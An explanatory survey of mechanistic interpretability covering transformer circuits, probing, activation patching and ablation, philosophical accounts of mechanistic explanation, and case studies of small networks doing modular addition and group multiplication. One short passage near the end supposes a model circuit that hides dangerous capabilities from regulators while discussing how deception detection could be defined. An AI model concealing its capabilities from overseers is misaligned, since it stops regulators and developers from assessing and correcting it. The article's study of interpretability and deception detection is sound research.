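# Mechanistic interpretability: circuits, features and what counts as an explanation

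## What the field studies and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look for parts of the network with an identifiable role and try to show how those parts together produce a given behaviour. The field exists because of how people build neural networks. A network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. During training, an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the constants in those operations, called weights, until the outputs fit a large body of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. It calls the difference between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it the "interpretability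 gap".

Anyone who has a network's weights can run it, print every intermediate number (the activations), change one of them and run it again. Biologists have no comparable access to a brain. But reading these numbers is not enough to understand why a language model continued a film review with "great" rather than "terrible". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares the task to trying to turn a compiled binary back into readable source code. The binary determines everything the program will do, but it lacks the names and the division into parts that would let a person follow it.

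### The parts of a transformer

Much of the research now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token's position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which comes from a learned table. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

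The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. If x_j is the vector at position j, a head adds W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j to the vector at position i. The numbers A_ij set how much the head takes from each position, and the matrices W_V and W_O set what it copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, so a researcher can study which positions a head reads from independently of what it copies.

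The other type, the multilayer perceptron or MLP layer, processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has entries. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries, passes it through a simple non-linear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Neurons have proved harder to explain than attention layers. Elhage and colleagues left them out and analysed attention-only transformers with at most two layers, when the language model GPT-3 already had 96.

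Layers read from the residual stream and write to it by matrix multiplication, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix to match without changing the model's behavior. No single entry of the vector is therefore special, and researchers look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of entries. For a direction d of length one and an activation vector a, the dot product a · d measures how far the activation points along d.

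### One example for the basic terms

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used nearly every standard tool to study one small question, how a language model keeps track of whether a text is positive or negative. Their simplest test was a template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", filled with either two positive words or two negative ones. A model that follows the review should continue the positive version with a word such as "great" and the negative version with a word such as "terrible". They ran this test on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and did related tests on the openly available Pythia models.

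A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents in its activations. One hypothesis is that sentiment corresponds to a single direction in the activations, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. To find such a direction, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Tigges and colleagues recorded the activation vector a at each adjective and fitted a logistic regression, 1/(1 + exp(−w · a)), to tell positive adjectives from negative ones. The learned vector w, scaled to length one, is the direction. Subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one gave almost the same direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. A word's activation along this direction also depends on context. In "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" starts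 out negative and turns positive by the tenth layer.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on "This movie was great", stores the activations, then runs it on "This movie was terrible" and overwrites one part's activation with the stored value. If the logits shift back towards the positive answer, that part carries the difference between the two sentences. The researcher can also patch a single direction, given by a unit vector d, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The new activation is then a + (a′ · d − a · d)d, where a is the original activation in the second run and a′ is the stored one.

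A direction can detect a property very well even if patching along it has little effect on the network's output. Tigges and colleagues patched activations along several candidate sentiment directions in Pythia-1.4b, including one they had fitted to maximise the effect of patching. Patching along the fitted direction reversed the predicted sentiment in every toy review, compared with 86% for the probe's direction and none for a random direction. On real sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, the fitted direction still reversed 54% of predictions, but the probe's direction reversed only 17%. When the team instead used the two kinds of direction to sort words into positive and negative in GPT-2 small, the probe was slightly more accurate, at 89% against 86%.

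Ablation removes an activation instead of swapping it for another. A researcher sets a part's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much the behaviour degrades. Directional ablation does this along only one direction. Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy on Treebank classification. Nearly half of that loss came from ablating the direction at commas alone, which suggests that the model gathers a clause's sentiment at the punctuation mark and reads it from there. The other 24% remained, so this direction did not account for all of the above-chance accuracy.

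Steering uses a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 the start of an enthusiastic review and, at every step of generation, added a negative multiple of the sentiment direction to the first layer's activations. Larger multiples made the continuation more hostile, and the text stayed mostly coherent. They interpreted this result cautiously because large additions can push activations into ranges that never arise in normal use.

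A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. The circuit for the film-review template in GPT-2 small consisted of nine attention heads. Some of them copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the later word "movie". Others copy it from all three words to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. The intermediate step at "movie" was surprising because the simplest mechanism would have copied sentiment directly from the adjective and the verb to the final position.

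### The three claims of 2020

Most of this vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) about image recognition. They reported on their long study of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and summarized their outlook in three claims, which they labelled speculative.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" first claims that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions (often simply to single neurons), and that they can be rigorously studied and understood. Its strongest example is a family of neurons that detect curves, each tuned to a different orientation. When the researchers searched for the images that made these neurons fire most, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the one tuned to the next orientation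 started. They also wrote a set of weights by hand, based on their understanding of how the detectors work, and the result closely imitated the original detectors. They acknowledged that this evidence could not rule out some rare other stimulus that also makes the neurons fire.

The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied rigorously. The weights from an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one form a five-by-five grid in which the positive values trace a curve. A reader can see the algorithm in the grid: at each point along the expected curve, the later detector checks for a short segment running in the right direction. Similarly, window detectors excite a car detector at the top of its field of view, and wheel detectors excite it at the bottom. Olah and colleagues considered such accounts falsifiable because someone who understands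 a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

The word "circuit" is now used more broadly than in *Zoom In*, where the nodes are features and the edges are the weights between them. In the nine-head circuit for film reviews, the nodes are whole attention heads, with no account of each head's individual weights. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of the field, defines a circuit as the minimal subgraph responsible for a given task. This definition covers both kinds, though they offer rather different amounts of explanation.

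The third claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different networks and tasks. The evidence for it was thin. Researchers had found curve detectors and one other low-level feature in several image networks of different design, which Olah and colleagues themselves called anecdotal evidence. They did not think the programme would fail if universality were false. But if features recur, researchers can build a catalogue and reuse it on the next network. Otherwise they have to investigate each important network from scratch, which is much more work.

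The essay also reported the main obstacle to the first claim, which is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two such neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can read it the way they can read the curve grid. Olah and colleagues attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, their term for when a network spreads a feature over many neurons to fit in more features than it could otherwise hold.

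### The contrast with saliency maps

When *Zoom In* appeared, the dominant way to explain an image classifier was a saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels on which the classification supposedly depends. The basic version computes the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for a class and x is the image. For each pixel, the gradient measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Methods of this type are called input attribution, and many of them refine the basic gradient.

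In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published two years earlier, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such pictures depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they compared the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as it should. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced practically the same map even when every learned weight had been randomised. Its output looked much like that of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model.

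Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as a step towards better evaluation and explicitly not as a verdict on existing methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) supports this caution with evidence that the outcome depends on the task and the data. When images contain two objects and only one determines the label, guided backpropagation highlights the right object and passes a modified version of the test. Neither this result nor the earlier one can settle how good the method is, because nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a network would be.

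There would be a case for looking inside the model even without these failures, because a saliency map has only one value per pixel or word of the input and so cannot show intermediate steps. A perfect map of the film review would mark the adjective and the verb, but it could not show that some heads first copy their sentiment to the word "movie" and that other heads then read it from there.

### What "mechanistic" means

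Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods. The term has since acquired several meanings, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four. The narrow technical sense covers research that identifies causal mechanisms leading from input to output through the network's intermediate activations. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals. The patching experiments are mechanistic in the narrow sense, but the sentiment probe on its own is mechanistic only in the broad sense.

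The other two senses of "mechanistic" concern people more than methods. The word can refer to any work from the community that formed around circuits research. More broadly, it can refer to all interpretability research, especially on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace this usage to a historical accident. Researchers in natural language processing had been analysing language models since about 2016, using probes, attention patterns and studies of single neurons. The circuits researchers turned from images to language in 2021 and attracted newcomers, many of whom worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Both groups published mostly on blogs and forums and often did not know the earlier literature. The older community complained, with some justice, that the newer one kept reinventing its tools.

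Methods no longer separate the two groups. A widely read 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher in the newer community, classed activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper it credited with the technique, although other researchers had applied patching to neural networks in 2020. Gradient-based attribution, which the term was meant to exclude, has returned as one tool among others, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that reviewers now often count probing as mechanistic too. They define the field by what its research produces, which is a translation of the network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand.

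Some researchers who work on causality want a stricter standard, under which an explanation must give the complete causal pathway from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe show how much this requires using the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", these heads find an earlier "A" and attend to the token that followed it, which helps the model predict "B". A complete explanation would also have to cover how the model detects that the text repeats in pairs, and how it gets from the attended token to the prediction. Most of the field's early work would not meet this standard, and few researchers had adopted it as of 2024.

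## What a mechanistic explanation has to provide

The demand for a complete causal pathway has a counterpart in the work of a group of philosophers of science called the new mechanists. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, counts William Bechtel, Carl Craver, Lindley Darden, Peter Machamer and Stuart Glennan among them. They started mostly from biology, where scientists usually explain something by describing how it works rather than by deriving it from a universal law.

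### Mechanisms, gaps and sketches

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. When a signal makes the inside less negative, the change repels positive charges in a corkscrew-shaped part of the channel protein. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore. Another part of the protein then bends into the pore, where its charges make the channel selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow in and raise the voltage further. The protein and the ions are the entities, and repelling, turning and flowing are activities.

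On this account, a complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between start and finish. In a diagram such as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what that activity is. Machamer and colleagues say that the description "bottoms out" in whatever a field accepts as unproblematic, so it does not have to reach fundamental physics. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions. By the same reasoning, an account of how a model handles film reviews in terms of attention heads and an account of curve detectors in terms of single weights can both be mechanistic, although they stop at different depths.

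The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that mechanists have generally avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. Franklin-Hall thinks the mechanistic account needs further constraints on what counts as explanatory.

Craver partly supplied them in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, which places descriptions of mechanisms on a scale. A mechanism sketch, at one end, names some of the parts but has gaps, often hidden behind words such as "encodes" or "processes". An ideally complete description, at the other end, includes everything relevant to the behaviour. A diagram of the film-review circuit with an arrow labelled "copies sentiment" is a sketch until someone shows how the head's matrices do the copying.

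Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability for deciding which parts are relevant. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if intervening on the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. Researchers carry out the first half of this test on a neural network through ablation and activation patching. For the second half, they can change the input so that the network does something else and record whether the part's activation changes.

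The second half matters because some parts are necessary without doing anything specific. Suppose a neuron has the same activation on every input. Setting it to zero may ruin the network's predictions, because later layers depend on that constant, and a researcher who ran only this test might count the neuron as part of the circuit for sentiment. But its activation stays the same whatever the review says, so replacing it with its average would leave the predictions unchanged.

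### Marr's levels and the full list of weights

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it uses to turn one into the other. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, in a computer chip circuit that adds two numbers, the computation is addition. The algorithm might work through the binary digits from right to left, carrying a one where necessary. The implementation is logic gates made of transistors. An engineer could use a different algorithm for the same computation, or different hardware for the same algorithm, so knowing one level is not enough to determine the others.

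Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply these levels to neural networks. Researchers know essentially everything about the implementation level, which consists of matrix multiplications with the weights and the hardware that performs them, but they lack knowledge of the other two levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the full record of a network's computation on one input the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that the input produces the output.

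The record is complete in the sense that it has no gaps, since every intermediate number follows from earlier ones by checkable arithmetic. It fails Craver's standard, because a complete description in his sense contains what is relevant to the behaviour, and the record does not separate the relevant numbers from the rest. It is also no shorter or more general than the computation itself. The weights do predict the output for every possible input, but only if someone runs the network, and then the prediction is just an observation of the behaviour that needed explaining.

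### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the usual tools of neuroscience, given complete data about a system's lowest level, would reveal the levels above it. They chose a processor that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 from the Apple I and Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal. They had access to the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

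First they removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain lesions. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game because they implement simple functions, such as addition, that one game needed and the others did not. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from these results that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor.

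This result also shows a limit of Craver's test. A transistor of this kind could well pass the test in both directions, because removing it stops the game and its activity may differ when the chip runs another game. It would then correctly count as a component of the mechanism, but the test would not show what it does.

Next, Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular stimuli. They knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they showed as examples had no direct role in setting brightness. The correlation probably came from differences between stages of the game.

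The other analyses gave similarly mixed results:

- Clustering the transistors by their connections produced several "types", some of which did have a common function, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- Average activity in different regions showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings. In the chip they are by-products of the computation.
- Granger causality, a statistical method that checks whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another, correctly found that the registers (small stores for intermediate values) affect the accumulator, where results collect. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
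- Reducing all the activity to six underlying signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This still did not show how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed real structure but produced nothing close to the description that an electrical engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and routes numbers through an adder. More data would not have helped, since they already had all of it. They recommended that neuroscientists test their methods on artificial systems whose workings they know.

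Several of these analyses resemble methods used in interpretability. Removing a transistor is ablation, and matching a transistor to pixel brightness is similar to matching a neuron to the images that excite it. But the experiment does not show that such methods must fail on neural networks. Jonas and Kording described their use of the methods as naive, and they thought the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers try to arrange this with narrow templates like the one for film reviews. They can also start from a hypothesis about the algorithm. Finding the right hypothesis about a system's structure is hard, but Jonas and Kording expected that it would be fairly easy to test.

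### Four conditions for a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation is a valid piece of mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes a method for choosing tokens from the network's probabilities, and perhaps web search or several cooperating models. Reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes before its answer is therefore a way to study the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the model-level requirement reflects how the field happened to develop, and that model-level explanations may be insufficient where behaviour depends heavily on the surrounding software.

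An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist in the network. Suppose someone says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed the pen. This explanation describes causes and effects, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist.

The term "causal-mechanistic" repeats the requirement of a continuous chain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanation with three other kinds. A statistical explanation relies on correlation, such as higher ice cream sales on days with more shark attacks. An explanation by purpose is that the heart exists to pump blood. An explanation by law is that a metal rod expanded when heated because all metals do. The causal-mechanistic explanation is that the atoms in the hot rod vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing and lengthens the rod.

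Finally, a falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Most published circuits leave steps out, so they would not qualify under a strict reading of the third condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more lenient when they assess actual methods, and give partial credit to those that explain one part of a network and could contribute to an end-to-end account. The straightforward explanation, by contrast, meets all four conditions. So the definition separates mechanistic interpretability from other research, but not good explanations from useless ones.

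They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also closely match the network's activations. A program that looks up sums in a table and one that carries digits give the same outputs, but at most one can be explanatorily faithful to a given adding circuit.

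### Explanatory virtues and how current methods score

In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask how to choose between valid explanations that conflict. They had in mind a real case in which two research teams studying the same algebraic task proposed incompatible mechanisms for what appeared to be the same network. They answer with a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

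Several of these criteria concern how an explanation E relates to the observations x₁, …, xₙ. Its accuracy is P(x | E), the probability it assigns to those observations. It is precise if its predictions rule out many possible observations. Its co-explanation is log [P(x | E) / ∏ P(xᵢ | E)], which is high when the explanation connects observations that would otherwise look independent. Unification is the average of the same quantity over the data one might observe. Fruitfulness is accuracy on data that were not available when the explanation was devised.

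Other virtues concern the explanation's form. It should be consistent, simple, and plausible given background knowledge, and it should appeal to general laws where there are any. It should also be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log P(x | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity. Any small edit then either makes it less accurate or adds more complexity than the improvement is worth. An explanation that people can patch after every failed prediction does poorly on this measure.

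They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. The straightforward explanation fails all three, even though it is perfectly accurate. They then assess four current methods.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (grouping similar inputs or activations and treating each group alike) | Easy to simplify, testable | Gives no causal mechanism, usually not very accurate |
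| Sparse autoencoders | Aim at accuracy and simplicity, reuse one dictionary for many activations | Easy to vary, since researchers can enlarge the dictionary and some entries barely affect the output |
| Circuits | Causal, testable by intervention | Little connection between circuits for different tasks, no general laws |
| Compact proofs (turning an explanation into a guarantee about the network's accuracy) | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly, usually need a causal mechanism to work | Nobody knows how to scale them to much larger models |

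Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highest. They think the field as a whole neglects unification and general laws, and they compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved or interact.

The two researchers assigned these scores by their own judgement, using a written rubric with three grades, so the scores carry less weight than the formulas might suggest. Simplicity is especially hard to score because it can be measured by the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the right measure for interpretability is still an open question. Until it is answered, the framework cannot be used to choose between closely matched explanations by calculation.

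### Terms the field leaves undefined

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that some disagreements in the field come from unclear concepts. It discusses three: decomposition, feature and deception.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, though researchers often talk as if there were. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single step or explain it by ion channels that open and close, and neither level is the real one. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it, but they also hold that a network contains a unique idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to uncover.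 They argue that an explanation far from the truth could hardly predict the activations at every layer and the effects of interventions. This is a good reason to trust an explanation that passes such tests, but a weaker reason to think that only one explanation could pass them. Even on the view of Williams and colleagues, if two accounts predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong.

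"Feature" is ambiguous in a different way. It can mean something inside the network, such as a direction in the activations, or a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Finding out what a model represents takes different experiments from finding out where it represents it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. The probing, ablation and patching experiments on film reviews address these criteria in turn.

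Deception is harder to define. On the standard philosophical view, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false, so a deception detector would have to find something like an intention inside the model. Whether current models have intentions is highly controversial. Williams and colleagues add that concealment is not always bad. They imagine one circuit that hides dangerous capabilities from regulators and another that withholds the home addresses of public figures. A purely technical description might put them in the same category because both suppress information, but a developer should remove the first and keep the second.

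### Five separate demands

These texts contain at least five different demands on an explanation, and an explanation can meet some of them without meeting the others.

- Causal faithfulness: the steps in the explanation match steps in the network, so that intervening on one has the same effect as intervening on the other. The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise.
- Coverage: the explanation accounts for all of the behaviour it claims to explain, on all the inputs it claims to cover.
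- Compression: the explanation is much shorter than the computation it describes. Compact proofs measure this by the work needed to check a proof.
- Intelligibility to a person: someone can follow the explanation and reason with it. Compression does not guarantee this, because a zip file is shorter than the original document and much harder to read.
- Prediction of new cases: the explanation gives correct answers about inputs or interventions that nobody used in finding it.

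Researchers disagree about whether any explanation of a large model could meet all five. Even in the film-review example, coverage conflicts with compression. "The model represents sentiment along one direction" is a short explanation, but the model kept 24% of its above-chance accuracy after that direction was ablated. To explain the rest, researchers would have to add further directions or parts, perhaps including some that matter only for unusual phrasing. Each addition would cover more cases but make the explanation longer, and a complete explanation might be close to the full computation. Where they should stop depends on what the explanation is for. The one direction is enough to make a generated review more hostile, but guaranteeing that the model never misjudges a review would require understanding the rest as well.

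## Small networks explained in full, and how completeness is measured

Some researchers train a very small network on a mathematical task with a finite list of inputs, so that they know every correct answer and can compare an explanation with the network case by case. Nobody can do this for a language model's behaviour on film reviews, because nobody can list every possible review.

### Addition on a circle

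Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and produced a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised these first and only much later began to answer nearly all the others correctly, which suggested that it had found a general method.

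According to Nanda and colleagues, the method treats numbers as angles. A number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. P is the modulus, and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. The embedding stores each angle as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa).

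The attention and MLP layers then add the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The coordinates of 9 are (0, −1) and those of 5 are (−0.87, 0.5). Putting them into the identities gives (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c:

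cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score peaks at the right answer. For 9 + 5, candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and candidate 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate, so one matrix multiplication is enough to compute the scores.

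With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because eight steps take it 112/113 of the way round. On the circle with k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99. If all five circles had equal weight, this wrong answer would total 1.4 and the right one 5.

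Nanda and colleagues looked for signs of the algorithm at every stage of the network. They analyzed the embedding with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significantly present, and later parts of the network used five of those. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits was almost exactly a combination of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The neurons' activations along these directions matched cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), as expected from the identities, and these terms explained 93% to 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

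They also found that ablating any one of the five frequencies in the logits significantly raised the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, while ablating everything except those five lowered it by 70%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency closely approximated the activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the polynomials raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

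Deleting the unexplained remainder lowered the loss, so the remainder was probably noise and not part of the solution. But the resulting network is slightly better at addition than the one the team set out to explain. The mechanism is also only partly explained, because the polynomials are curves fitted to the neurons' activations. They do not show why neurons that only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero (a function called ReLU) should produce products such as cos(wa)cos(wb).

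### A second algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some use a different method. They call the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the Clock. The Clock multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b, and attention can help with this because a head multiplies whatever it copies by attention weights that depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but the transformer with constant attention used the other method, which they call the Pizza.

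The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210 degrees, halfway between the centre and the rim. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the same direction but further out, and the midpoint between 1 and 1 lies on the rim at 30 degrees. All three pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the same straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line is nearest, or which slice of the pizza contains the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

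We can tell which algorithm a network uses from its logits. In the Clock they follow cos(w(a+b−c)). In the Pizza they follow |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)), where the extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The Pizza should therefore be less accurate when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, but the answers are 8 and 10. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one of its circles, it failed at the predicted distances between a and b, and its overall accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles the accuracy rose to 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

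On each circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in this network's logits. The Clock formula explained about 75%, even though it describes the wrong algorithm. A team that knew only the Clock could easily have taken the remaining quarter for noise, especially after finding the circles that the Clock predicts. A good fit is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared it with the fit of a rival. These results do not refute Nanda and colleagues, since the ordinary transformer in the comparison did behave like a Clock. A later section covers the general problem of several explanations fitting one network.

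Zhong and colleagues then varied the width of the network and gradually changed the strength of attention between the two designs. The learned algorithm switched sharply from one type to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. So even for modular addition, an explanation of one network may not apply to a slightly different one.

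### The dispute over group multiplication

The integers under modular addition form a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The rule has to be associative, one element (the identity) has to leave the others unchanged, and every element needs an inverse that undoes it. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other. Several teams trained networks with a single layer of neurons to take two elements x and y of such a group and output their product, x⋆y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi had the teams' disagreement about these networks in mind when they proposed their explanatory virtues.

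Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the Clock. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(x) to every element x so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(x⋆y), and scores each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(x⋆y⋆z⁻¹). If z is the right answer, x⋆y⋆z⁻¹ is the identity and the trace is at its maximum. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane. The trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2cos θ, so the score is twice the Clock's cos(w(a+b−c)).

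*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) examined the same kind of network and described something closer to a process of elimination. In this account, each neuron tests whether the product belongs to a particular set, such as all rearrangements that move object 2 to position 4. If it does, the contributions of x and y cancel out; otherwise, the neuron can fire and raise the scores of the candidates outside the set. Cosets are the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group, and the contributions of x and y to a neuron are roughly constant within each block.

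In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) confirmed both sets of observations in every network they examined but judged both explanations incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the neurons' matrix multiplication as a black box. Stander and colleagues had not specified the weights precisely enough. Many choices of weights cancel out on the right set, but some of them also nearly cancel in many other cases, which would make the network unreliable. Their account also omitted the bias, a constant that the network adds to each logit.

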